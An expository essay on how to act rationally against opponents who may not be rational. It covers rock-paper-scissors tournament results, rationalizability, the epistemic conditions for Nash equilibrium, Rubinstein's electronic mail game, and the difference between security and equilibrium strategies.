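# Acting rationally against opponents who may not be rational: equilibrium, prediction and learning

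## The problem and the terms it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result also depends on what other people choose. It grew out of parlour games, and John von Neumann published a theory of them in 1928. In 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the field's pioneering book. In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one stable combination of strategies, now called a Nash equilibrium. Much of the theory describes players who choose well and expect others to do the same. Real opponents make mistakes, keep to habits and copy whatever worked last time, so a player who wants to do her best against them has to work out how much of the standard advice still applies.

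Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the difficulty. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and suppose the opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium strategy is to pick each throw with probability one third. It wins, loses and ties equally often whatever the opponent does, so its average gain is always zero. Throwing paper every time does better against this opponent, because it beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.25 a throw. But a player who always throws paper is predictable. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the player loses 1 on every throw.

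In practice, a program that predicts its opponents can score far more than one that plays randomly. Billings (1999), in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, barred purely random players from his contest for rock-paper-scissors programs, and said one would be sure to finish in the middle of the field because it exploits nobody. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, later ran 43 programs from Billings's contests against one another in matches of 1,000 throws. Random play averaged 0 points a match and the best program, Greenberg, averaged about 288. Always throwing rock averaged a loss of 610, and lost all 1,000 throws to the program that countered it best. Greenberg never lost to any of the 43 by more than about 4 points on average, so it gave up almost no safety by predicting opponents in that field. This result covers only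 those 43 opponents, though. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new programs to beat each entrant, these usually exposed bigger weaknesses than the other entrants had.

People are less good at exploiting patterns in their opponents' play. *Behavior in Strategic Settings* (2019) covers a 2007 Facebook version of rock-paper-scissors with hundreds of thousands of players. An experienced player staking a dollar on each throw would have won about 1.5 cents a throw. The best response to the statistical pattern in opponents' throws would have won 14.3 cents, and equilibrium play would have broken even. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, remark that equilibrium players never win the human championships, but they expect two people who play each other for long enough to drift towards equilibrium play.

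### Games, strategies and beliefs

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to every player for each combination of actions. In the stag hunt, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters lose sight of each other. Each must decide alone whether to keep hunting a deer, which takes two people to catch, or settle for a hare, which takes one. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the hunter choosing the row.

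| | Partner hunts deer | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt deer** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hunt hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player using a mixed strategy fixes a probability for each action and lets chance pick. Tossing a coin to choose between deer and hare is a mixed strategy, and so is playing rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. A strategy's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Against a partner who hunts deer 80% of the time, hunting deer has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, hunting hare always yields 1, and the coin toss has an expected payoff of 1.3, halfway between the two.

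If the hunter cannot see her partner, that 80% is part of her belief, the set of probabilities she assigns to what the other will do. A best response is an action or strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given strategy or belief. At 80% her best response is deer, and it stays deer until the probability drops to one half. Players often form beliefs by counting an opponent's past moves. In an example from *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), an opponent has thrown rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds, and the natural estimate is that he will keep throwing them with those frequencies. The best response to that belief is scissors, with an expected payoff of 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 per throw.

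A rational player chooses an action that maximises her expected payoff given her own beliefs, which may be wrong or even silly. The definition has no special rule for dealing with people. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), puts other people's acts alongside "chance events, natural disasters and acts of God" as facts about an uncertain world. What other people want and how sensible they are matter only because they help her predict their actions.

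A payoff measures how much a player wants an outcome, for whatever reason, rather than how much money she receives. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, such as being able to compare any two and never ranking them in a circle, behaves as if she were maximising the average of some such number. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*, a chapter of their textbook *Multiagent Systems*, point out that a player who is "self-interested" in this sense may well want good things to happen to others.

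A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, each a best response to the others. Both hunters going for deer is one equilibrium, and both going for hare is another. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) divides the definition into two requirements: every player best-responds to her beliefs, and those beliefs are correct. Rationality guarantees only the first. One hunter may expect company and go for the deer while the other expects to be alone and takes a hare. Both are rational, but they are not in equilibrium. Even common knowledge of rationality (everyone is rational, everyone knows it, and so on without end) does not rule this out, because it does not make their expectations match.

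Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. The stag hunt is not, since both hunters can do well together. In either kind of game, a player's security level is the highest expected payoff she can guarantee whatever the others do. She can guarantee 0 in rock-paper-scissors by playing each move with probability one-third, and 1 in the stag hunt by hunting hare. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategies are exactly those that guarantee the security level. In other games, an equilibrium strategy may not guarantee it. Hunting deer is part of an equilibrium in the stag hunt, but it yields 0 if the partner hunts hare. A strategy's exploitability is how far its expected payoff falls below the security level against the best counter. Always throwing paper has an exploitability of 1 per throw, the maximum possible.

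A repeated game is a single game, the stage game, played repeatedly by the same players. A strategy has to give a choice after every possible history of play, as in "throw whatever would have beaten his last throw". After only ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors there are 9 to the power of 10, or about 3.5 billion, possible histories, and a full strategy covers all of them. Shoham and his coauthors take this as a reason to doubt that players in complicated repeated games ever survey their options in the way equilibrium reasoning requires.

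### Four ways an opponent can fall short

The opponent may choose a dominated action, one that gives him a lower payoff than some alternative whatever the others do. The usual example is cooperating in the prisoners' dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff against both a cooperator (3 against 2) and a defector (1 against 0), so no belief about the other player makes cooperation a best response. A single dominated move therefore shows that the opponent is irrational, provided the payoffs are right.

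An opponent may also act rationally on wrong beliefs. A hunter who goes after a deer because he is sure his partner has done the same is rational, even if the partner is hunting hare instead. Rock-paper-scissors has no dominated actions, since each throw is the best choice for a player who expects a particular throw from his opponent, as rock is for one who expects scissors. A player who keeps throwing rock may therefore be rational but badly informed, and no single throw can show whether he is rational.

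Many opponents follow a fixed rule. The contest programs that Lanctot and colleagues describe include one that always throws rock, one that throws 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors, and one that takes its throws from the digits of pi. The 20-20-60 program is a stationary opponent, meaning that it draws each move from the same probabilities whatever has happened before. An opponent who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order also follows a fixed rule but is not stationary. He throws each exactly a third of the time, so counting his throws does not distinguish him from an equilibrium player, but anyone who spots the cycle can then win every round.

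Human habits tend to hang on the last result. The experiments that *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reviews show people repeating a throw after a win and changing it after a loss. In the study behind Discover's *Study finds that most people suck at Rock, Paper, Scissors*, people faced a computer that played the equilibrium mix, and they too switched more after a loss or a draw. They also threw rock a little too often, but not by a statistically significant margin, so the rock-lover is a handier example than he is a typical opponent. (Against that computer the habit was free, because every strategy earns 0 against the equilibrium mix.)

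Finally, he may learn by a simple rule. In fictitious play, the classic example, he counts the other player's past moves, assumes that their proportions are her mixed strategy, and best-responds to it. The Facebook game showed each player the opponent's record before the match, and 47% of experienced players reacted to it in a statistically detectable way. Even so, *Behavior in Strategic Settings* estimates that players ignored the record in roughly 74% of throws and best-responded to it in about 18.5%.

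The line between a habit and a learning rule is blurry. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays to beat the last throw responds to events but never gets better at the game. An opponent cares about whether an exploit keeps working. Paper will always beat a program that only plays rock, but a program that counts its opponent's throws will respond to repeated paper by switching to scissors.

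### Irrational, unknown, or after something else

Not knowing whether an opponent is rational differs from knowing that he isn't. A player facing a stranger in a rock-paper-scissors tournament may be up against an expert or someone who favours rock, so she needs a strategy that does tolerably well against both. If she has watched him make a hundred throws and counted fifty rocks, she can use that pattern against him. Knowing only that he is irrational would help her very little, because there are endless ways of failing to maximise, and she cannot compute a best response until she has some idea which one is his.

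An opponent with unusual goals may be perfectly rational. Suppose one player in the prisoners' dilemma feels bad enough about defecting on a cooperator to lower her payoff for doing so from 3 to 1. She now gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for defecting on a cooperator, 0 for cooperating alone and 1 for mutual defection. These are a hunter's payoffs in the stag hunt, so she will cooperate whenever she thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. An observer who knew only the original payoffs would think she was choosing a dominated action, and would be surprised when she stopped cooperating on hearing that her partner planned to defect. Such preferences are not rare. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* cites experiments in which people give up payoff for fairness or to return a favour.

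Game theorists use different tools for opponents with unusual goals and opponents who make mistakes. In a Bayesian game, players are uncertain about one another's payoffs but assume that everyone maximises their expected payoff, so the model can include a player who cooperates out of guilt but not one who blunders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with epistemic game theory, which studies what players believe about each other and lets a player believe that the others will choose irrationally. A theorist who can choose the payoffs freely can make any action look rational, so unusual goals explain an action only if there is evidence for them apart from the action itself.

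### What advice can guarantee

Advice on how to play comes with a promise of some sort, and the five common ones are easy to muddle.

A payoff floor is the simplest guarantee. If a player follows the advice, she earns at least her security level in expectation, whatever her opponent does. Playing rock, paper and scissors with probability one-third each has this property. The guarantee covers only her expected payoff, so she can still lose ten throws in a row.

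She may want a payoff close to that of a best response, not just a guaranteed minimum. Again only she has to follow the advice, but the guarantee holds only for a stated class of opponents, most often stationary ones. No strategy can guarantee this against every opponent. Suppose that in a long repeated prisoners' dilemma she may face either an opponent who always cooperates or one who cooperates until she defects and then defects forever. Against the first she should always defect, for 3 a round. Against the second she should cooperate for 2 a round, since one defection leaves her with at most 1 a round from then on. She can't tell which one she faces without defecting, which would permanently end the second opponent's cooperation. A popular alternative places no conditions on the opponent but sets a lower target, the payoff that the best single action would have earned against his actual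 moves. Her regret is the amount by which she falls short of that target.

Correct prediction means that her forecasts come to match the opponent's play. Only she has to follow the forecasting rule, but her beliefs have to allow for the kind of opponent he is. Counting throws works against the stationary rock-lover, whose tallies settle at 50%, 25% and 25%. Against the man who cycles through the throws, the tallies settle at a third each and she never sees the cycle. If she updates her beliefs by probability theory, the usual formal condition is that her starting beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategy he actually uses. Even then she learns only about situations that arise in play. If she never defects against the grudge-holder, she will forecast his cooperation perfectly and never find out about the grudge.

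The remaining two promises concern where play ends up, and neither directly guarantees anyone a payoff. One is convergence of each period's play, which means that the strategies the players use from round to round settle down to an equilibrium. No player can bring this about alone, since an opponent in rock-paper-scissors who always throws rock will never be in equilibrium. Shoham and his coauthors note that most such results assume self-play, in which every player uses the same learning procedure.

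Convergence of average play is weaker, because only the long-run frequencies settle and the moves themselves may keep cycling. Fudenberg and Levine give an example with two actions, A and B, in which both players get 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. Both use fictitious play and start out thinking B slightly more likely, so both choose A. After seeing A, each thinks A more likely and chooses B. Both then switch back to A, and the cycle repeats forever. Each plays A half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but earns 0 in every round. Either player could have guaranteed an average of one half by tossing a coin each round.

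## Deciding what to assume about the other players

Before choosing a best response, a player has to decide how much to assume about her opponents. She might assume nothing beyond her own rationality. She might also assume that they are rational, that they know she is, and so on up to common knowledge of rationality. To expect a Nash equilibrium, she has to assume something about their beliefs as well. Stronger assumptions narrow down what the others will do, but they can be false in more ways.

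### Her own rationality

A rational player never chooses a dominated action, whoever her opponent is, because a dominated action is not a best response to any belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also proves the converse, that if no belief makes an action a best response, then some strategy, possibly a mixed one, dominates it. Suppose Top gives her 3 if her opponent goes left and 0 if he goes right, Middle gives her 0 and 3, and Bottom gives her 1 either way. Neither Top nor Middle dominates Bottom, but tossing a coin between them has an expected payoff of 1.5 whatever he does, so she should never choose Bottom. If Bottom gave her 2 either way, it would be her best choice if she thought left and right equally likely.

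This determines what to do in the prisoners' dilemma, but it rules out nothing in the stag hunt, where hunting deer and hunting hare are each the best choice given some belief about what the partner will do.

### Common knowledge of rationality

She can rule out more actions by assuming that the others also avoid dominated ones. In this game from the encyclopedia, Ann chooses the row, Bob chooses the column and Ann's payoff is listed first.

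| | c | l | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **y** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **z** | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

Bob gets 0 from r whatever Ann does, and at least 1 from l, so if he is rational, he won't choose r. Ann's only reason to choose z is the 4 she would get against r, since z gives her 0 against l and c. If she believes that Bob is rational, she should therefore drop z. The elimination stops there because Ann's best response is x to l and y to c, while Bob's is l to x and c to y.

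Removing r required only that Bob be rational, while removing z required that Ann be rational and believe that Bob was. Another round for Bob would have required him to believe that Ann believes he is rational. Common knowledge of rationality covers every such level, but a game with finitely many actions needs only finitely many.

In a two-player game, the actions that survive are the rationalizable ones. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, arrived at the idea independently and published it in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Bernheim, like Stalnaker, treats an opponent's choice as one more uncertain event. A player's action must be a best response to some belief, every action that this belief treats as possible must be justified in the same way, and so on without end. According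 to *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, Tan and Werlang (1984) and Bernheim (1985) proved that this amounts to common knowledge of rationality.

As with the two hunters, rationalizable play need not be an equilibrium. Ann may choose x expecting l while Bob chooses c expecting y. Each then gets 1, but both would get 3 in either of the game's pure-strategy equilibria.

In some games the elimination removes nothing. In matching pennies, each of two players shows one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Row may show heads because she expects heads from Column. He would show heads if he expected tails from her, she would show tails if she expected tails from him, and he would show tails if he expected heads from her, which is where the chain began. Every action is therefore rationalizable, as it is in rock-paper-scissors. Even a player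 who was certain that her opponent was rational, and certain of everything that follows from it, could not rule out any of his actions.

Bernheim's most striking example of how much rationalizability permits, which he credits to Mark Machina, is a game in which two people each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. The sensible choice is 1, since it never loses. But 50 is a best response for a player who is sure that her opponent will name 51, he might name 51 because he is sure that she will name 52, and so on without end. So every number is rationalizable. Naming 50 is consistent with everything she knows about the game, but it requires a certainty about her opponent that nobody would really have.

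Rationalizability has some use even against opponents who do not reason about each other's rationality. Bernheim shows that if every player best-responds to what the others did in the previous round, play in a finite game eventually consists only of rationalizable actions. Play may still cycle forever, as it can under fictitious play. For example, if Ann and Bob begin with x and c, they switch to y and l, then back again, and earn 1 each in every round.

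### What equilibrium requires

If each player is rational and knows what the others will choose, then each plays a best response to the rest, so their choices are by definition a Nash equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) point out in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that this holds even if the players don't believe the others are rational.

In their example, Rowena and Colin each choose C or D. Both get 2 if they both choose C, 1 if they both choose D, and 0 if they choose differently. Each is certain that the other will choose D, so D is the best response for both. But Rowena isn't sure why Colin is choosing D. She thinks there is a one-half chance that he is certain she will choose D, and a one-half chance that he thinks she is equally likely to choose C or D. In the second case, his expected payoff would be 1 from C and 0.5 from D, so choosing D would be irrational.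 She therefore gives a probability of one half to his being irrational. They still play an equilibrium, because she knows what he will do and her best response depends only on that.

Players usually have to work out what the others will do from what they know about them. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for two players assumes that each player knows the other's beliefs rather than the other's choice. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities she gives to the other player's actions. A fact is mutual knowledge if both players know it, meaning that they give it probability 1, whether or not each knows that the other does. If the payoffs, both players' rationality and both conjectures are mutual knowledge, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

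Colin knows Rowena's payoffs and her conjecture about him, and he knows that she is rational. Any action of hers that he thinks possible must therefore be a best response to her conjecture. Otherwise he would be giving positive probability to something he is certain won't happen. By the same argument, every action of his that she thinks possible is a best response to his conjecture about her. His conjecture can be treated as a mixed strategy for Rowena, and hers as a mixed strategy for Colin. Each puts weight only on best responses to the other, so together they are a Nash equilibrium.

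This argument does not use common knowledge, though Aumann and Brandenburger note that many theorists, themselves included, had written as if equilibrium depended on it. The theorem establishes equilibrium only in the players' conjectures, not necessarily in their actions. In matching pennies, its conditions imply that each player thinks the other equally likely to show heads or tails, but one of them will still lose the round, and neither can tell in advance which.

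With three or more players, two of them may disagree about a third, and a player may think that the others' choices are connected. Aumann and Brandenburger have Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, bets on the result. West gives him 3 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, and East always gives him 2. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads half the time, independently, so West is worth 1.5 on average and Matt chooses East. But Matt may think that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails and that the two will match three times out of four. West is then worth 2.25 to him, and he is rational to choose it. These beliefs are not an equilibrium, even though all three players can agree on the chances for each coin and Rowena and Colin can both correctly expect West.

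The theorem for three or more players therefore needs two stronger conditions. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, though mutual knowledge is still enough for payoffs and rationality. Together these conditions prevent Matt's mistake. If Colin's conjecture about Rowena is common knowledge, it must be the same whichever side of the coin he shows, so under the common prior his coin carries no information about hers. Aumann and Brandenburger use variations of Matt's story to show that both conditions are necessary. Matt still chooses West in versions where the players have a common prior and know one another's conjectures to any chosen finite number of levels, and in a version where the conjectures are common knowledge but there is no common prior.

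Aumann showed in 1987 that if the players have a common prior and are certain to be rational, but do not know one another's conjectures, their play follows a correlated equilibrium. This is a distribution over joint play from which no player gains by deviating after seeing her own recommended action.

What is rationalizable also depends on whether players can believe that the others' choices are correlated. Bernheim assumes that they treat those choices as independent, so with three or more players his procedure can remove actions that no strategy dominates. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Charles gets 3 from x if Ann chooses u, and 3 from z if she chooses d. He gets 2 from y if Ann chooses u and Bob chooses l, or if Ann chooses d and Bob chooses r, and he gets 0 otherwise. If he gives each of those two pairs of choices a probability of 1/2, y is his best choice, with an expected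 payoff of 2 against 1.5 for x or z. If he thinks Ann and Bob choose independently, no probabilities make y his best choice.

It is a strong assumption that one player knows another's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who has seen the statistics on customers' bargaining that the salesman relies on, but they caution against making too much of it. Bernheim considers where matching expectations might come from. Players who talk beforehand and agree on an equilibrium will probably keep to it, since each expects the other to. Without an agreement, they may share a habit of thought. In an example he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people have to meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two New Yorkers will tend to go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists to the Empire State Building. If a New Yorker has to meet a tourist and each knows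 what the other is, there is no obvious place, and being rational won't help them find one. Bernheim regards the expectation of equilibrium as a claim about psychology, whose plausibility varies from game to game.

A player who expects an equilibrium should be able to say what would align the other player's expectations with hers, such as a convention, an agreement or a long shared history. If she can't, assuming rationality lets her conclude only that the other player will choose a rationalizable action.

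### How much doubt the reasoning can take

Even that assumption can lead to a large loss if she is slightly wrong. In the next game the column player gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right, whatever the row player does.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | −100, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Left dominates Right for the column player. Once Right is eliminated, the row player gets 2 from Up and 1 from Down, so she chooses Up. The result, (Up, Left), is also the only Nash equilibrium. But if she thinks the column player will choose Right with probability p, her expected payoff from Up is 2(1 − p) − 100p, or 2 − 102p, which is less than the 1 she gets from Down when p is above 1/102. At a 2% chance of Right, the expected payoff from Up is −0.04.

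The threshold depends on how much she could gain or lose. Up earns her 1 more than Down if she is right about him and 101 less if she is wrong, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 101), or 1/102. If the −100 were −1, Up would be her better choice at any probability of Right below one third. The threshold is even higher in the earlier game, where z can't be Ann's best response unless she gives r a probability of at least 4/11, or about 36%. The elimination runs the same way in all three games, so a player has to look at the payoffs to see how confident she needs to be.

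The row player's risk is that the column player chooses Right, and irrationality is only one reason he might. He may also misread the table, choose Right by accident, or value Right more than she thinks. An irrational opponent may still choose Left. If she is sure that a rational column player would choose Left, and thinks an irrational one would be equally likely to choose either, she can accept up to a 1 in 51 chance that he is irrational.

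Beard and Beil tested a milder version of this choice in a 1994 experiment, and Wang (2025) tabulates the results in *Dominance-Solvable Games*. The first player could take 9.75 for certain or let the second player choose between two outcomes, one that paid the first player 10 and the second 5, and one that paid the first player 3 and the second 4.75. Letting the second player choose is worthwhile only if the second player picks the better outcome at least 96.4% of the time. Of the 35 first players, 66% took the safe amount. Of the 12 second players who got to choose, 10 (83%) chose the outcome that was better for themselves. At that rate, the first players who handed over the decision averaged about 8.8, less than the safe 9.75, though twelve people are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

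The first players also responded to the second player's incentives. When a bad choice cost the second player 2 instead of 0.25, only 47% of first players took the safe amount, although their own payoffs had not changed. When the safe option paid the second player 6, more than he could get by being trusted, 86% took it, in a version Wang labels "more resentment". In all six variants of the original game, every second player who got to choose picked the better outcome for himself. People therefore seem to be right that small mistakes are more likely than costly ones, but many of the cautious players in these variants gave up money unnecessarily.

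### Nearly common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives an example of what common knowledge can add to a fact that everyone already knows. Two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so each knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped her face. Nobody moves at the first ring, since each thinks the other may be the only messy one. But a diner who saw only clean faces would have wiped her own at once, so each now realises that her own face is messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither would have been sure that the other knew anyone was messy, so repeated ringing would not have led either to wipe her face.

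*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which even a very long chain of "I know that you know" is not as good as common knowledge. Two players must each choose A or B. A is usually the right choice for both, but in a rarer situation the right choice is B. Only the first player can see which situation they are in. If it is the rare one, her computer sends a message to the second player's computer, which automatically sends back a confirmation. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

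Suppose both players get 2 if they both make the right choice and 0 if they both make the wrong one. If they choose differently, the one who chose B loses 3 and the other gets 1.

In the usual situation A dominates B, so the first player chooses A. If the second player has received nothing, this is probably the usual situation, so he chooses A too. Now suppose that in the rare situation the first player has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either her message got lost or his confirmation did. Her message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because his confirmation could get lost only if her message had arrived. If 10% of messages get lost, the odds are 0.1 to 0.09, so it is about 53% likely that he received nothing and is choosing A. B would then earn her at most 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 3, or about −0.6, and A can't earn her less than 0, so she chooses A. If he has sent one confirmation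 and heard nothing more, it is likewise about 53% likely that she is choosing A, so he chooses A as well.

The same reasoning applies for any number of messages. After a hundred confirmations, both players know that they are in the rare situation, each knows that the other knows it, and so on through a hundred levels. They still choose A and get nothing. If the situation were common knowledge, both choosing B would be an equilibrium worth 2 to each of them.

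But the argument is a long chain of eliminations, and each step depends on the other player having followed all the earlier ones. A player who has seen a dozen confirmations may well doubt that the other player is reasoning this way. With these payoffs, B is her best response if she thinks there is more than a 75% chance that he will choose it. Both players could end up better off if he isn't perfectly rational.

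Researchers disagree about how much the result depends on Rubinstein's way of sending messages. *Faulty Communication* finds that it holds under more realistic message timing and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate on the riskier, more rewarding action as long as messages rarely fail. With the payoffs above, if the mediator writes to both players in the rare situation and each letter is lost independently, both can choose B on getting the letter whenever the chance of loss is below one quarter. This is possible because a player who gets the letter has good reason to think that the other has one too, whereas in Rubinstein's exchange, however many messages have gone through, each player thinks the last one he or she sent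 probably never arrived.

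## Playing an equilibrium or security strategy without a model of the opponent

A player who can't predict her opponent can still play her part of a Nash equilibrium or her security strategy, the one that maximizes her worst-case payoff. The two coincide in two-player zero-sum games, but in other games only the security strategy is sure to guarantee that payoff.

### Why equilibrium play is safe in two-player zero-sum games

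In this version of matching pennies, Row has a third option, Gamble, which wins her 2 if Column shows heads and loses her 3 if he shows tails. The table lists Row's payoffs, and Column's are their negatives.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 |
| **Gamble** | 2 | −3 |

If Row tosses her coin, her expected payoff is 0 whatever Column does. She can't guarantee more, because Column can toss his coin too, and then heads and tails each give her an average of 0 and Gamble gives her an average of −0.5. So 0 is her security level. Both players tossing their coins is also an equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing strategy.

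*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives a short proof that the two ideas always coincide in such games. Suppose Row and Column are playing an equilibrium in which Row's expected payoff is v. Column's strategy is a best response to hers, and in a zero-sum game a best response leaves her with as little as possible, so her strategy guarantees her an expected payoff of v. If another strategy guaranteed her more than v, it would earn more than v against Column's current strategy. She would then gain by switching to it, which contradicts the assumption that they are in equilibrium.

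Von Neumann's theorem of 1928 adds that the most Row can guarantee equals the lowest payoff Column can hold her to, which is called the value of the game. The theorem depends on mixed strategies. If the players above had to choose one action for certain, Row could guarantee only −1 and Column could hold her only to 1. The theorem also implies that when a zero-sum game has several equilibria, any pairing of the players' equilibrium strategies gives exactly the value, because each of Row's earns at least the value and each of Column's holds her to at most the value.

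The guarantee holds against any opponent, even one who knows Row's probabilities, as long as he can't see how her coin lands. Equilibrium play can also profit from mistakes without predicting them. If Row gambles while Column is tossing his coin, Column gains half a point a round on average. People make many mistakes of this sort in complicated games, and *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason programs that play equilibrium strategies often beat humans in two-player zero-sum games.

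### When the opponent's loss is not her gain

The next game is one by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler with a 2 changed to a 3. Sorin (2022) uses the original in *Value and Equilibrium* to argue that security and equilibrium are separate ideas. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left a quarter of the time. Column then earns 0.5 on average from either Left or Right. Row earns 0.75 on average from either Top or Bottom, since Top gives 3 × 0.25 and Bottom gives 1 × 0.75.

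Row can count on that 0.75 only if Column keeps to his mix, and he has no particular reason to. Against her half-and-half strategy he gets 0.5 whatever he does, so he could just as well play Right every time, which would reduce her payoff to 0.5. If she instead plays Top with probability 0.25, she earns 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 against Left and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 against Right. This is her security strategy, and its expected payoff against any opponent equals her equilibrium payoff.

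The two strategies differ because Row's equilibrium probabilities are set to make Column indifferent between his actions, so they depend on his payoffs rather than hers. If the 3 were 300, her equilibrium strategy would still be half and half, but her security strategy would put a probability of only 1/301 on Top. In a zero-sum game his payoffs mirror hers, so making him indifferent also makes her own payoff the same whichever action he takes. Here his payoffs don't mirror hers, and her payoff from the equilibrium strategy depends on his action.

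Half and half also doesn't make sense as a bet on what Column will do. If she thinks he will play Left more than a quarter of the time, she should always play Top, and if she thinks he will play it less often, she should always play Bottom. Half and half is a best response only if she believes he will play Left exactly a quarter of the time, and then every strategy earns 0.75, including the safe one.

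John Harsanyi called games like this "unprofitable", because equilibrium play earns the players no more than their security strategies do, and he argued in 1966 that it was rational to choose the security strategies. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, trace the later debate. Aumann and Maschler leaned the same way in 1972, and in 1985 Aumann wrote that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". Sorin agrees that no strong argument supports the equilibrium strategy when the players meet only once. (Aumann and Maschler did not think security strategies were above suspicion either. Their article, *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972), also has examples that they believed cast doubt on minimax play in zero-sum games with several moves.)

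However, the security strategies don't form an equilibrium. Column's security strategy is to play Left half the time, which guarantees him 0.5. If Row expected that, she would play Top every time and earn 1.5. If Column expected Row's security strategy, he would play Left every time and earn 0.75. A security strategy therefore suits a player who has no prediction of her opponent's play, but once she is confident that he is playing his own security strategy, she has a reason to switch to another.

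Hargreaves Heap and Seven go further than Harsanyi and prove that in some games two cautious players do strictly better than they would in any equilibrium. In the simple example below, each player can play Safe, Grab or Punish.

| | Safe | Grab | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Grab** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Punish** | 0, 1 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

Safe guarantees 1, and no strategy guarantees more, because against Punish, Safe earns 1 and the other two actions earn 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose Safe half the time, Grab three-eighths of the time and Punish one-eighth of the time, and each expects 1.5. If both play Safe, they get 2 each, which is more than they expect in equilibrium. But a player who expected the other to play Safe would play Grab and earn 3. Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that if both players have at least two actions and one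 has at least three, there are games in which both get more by playing cautiously than they expect in equilibrium, and this remains true after small changes to the payoffs.

The security strategy also requires less knowledge, since Row can work it out from her own payoffs even if she has misjudged what Column wants. In two-player games, linear programming finds security strategies quickly, but no known method of finding equilibria is guaranteed to be comparably fast.

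But a player who chooses a security strategy can miss large gains when both players would benefit from cooperating. In the stag hunt, the security strategy is to hunt the hare and give up any chance of the stag. That is hard to recommend to a hunter with a reliable partner.

### Several equilibria, or several opponents

An equilibrium strategy may not protect a player whose opponent has a different equilibrium in mind. In Rowena and Colin's game from the previous section, both get 2 if they both choose C, 1 if they both choose D, and 0 if they choose differently. Choosing C for certain is an equilibrium strategy, and so is choosing D for certain, but if Rowena picks C and Colin picks D, both get nothing. Rowena could have guaranteed herself an average of two-thirds by choosing C with probability 1/3, since that earns 2 × 1/3 against C and 1 × 2/3 against D.

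With three or more players, this can happen even in a game that is zero-sum and treats everyone alike. Ge and colleagues use a majority vote in which each of three players votes 0 or 1. If all three agree, no one gains or loses. Otherwise the two in the majority win half a point each and the third player loses a point. Everyone voting 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone voting 1. A player who follows the first equilibrium loses a point every round if the other two follow the second.

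No strategy guarantees her an equal share of this game, which is 0. Her safest strategy is to toss a coin, which still loses half a point a round on average against two opponents who always agree. In a two-player zero-sum game, any points her opponent gives up go to her, but in this game they may go to the other opponent.

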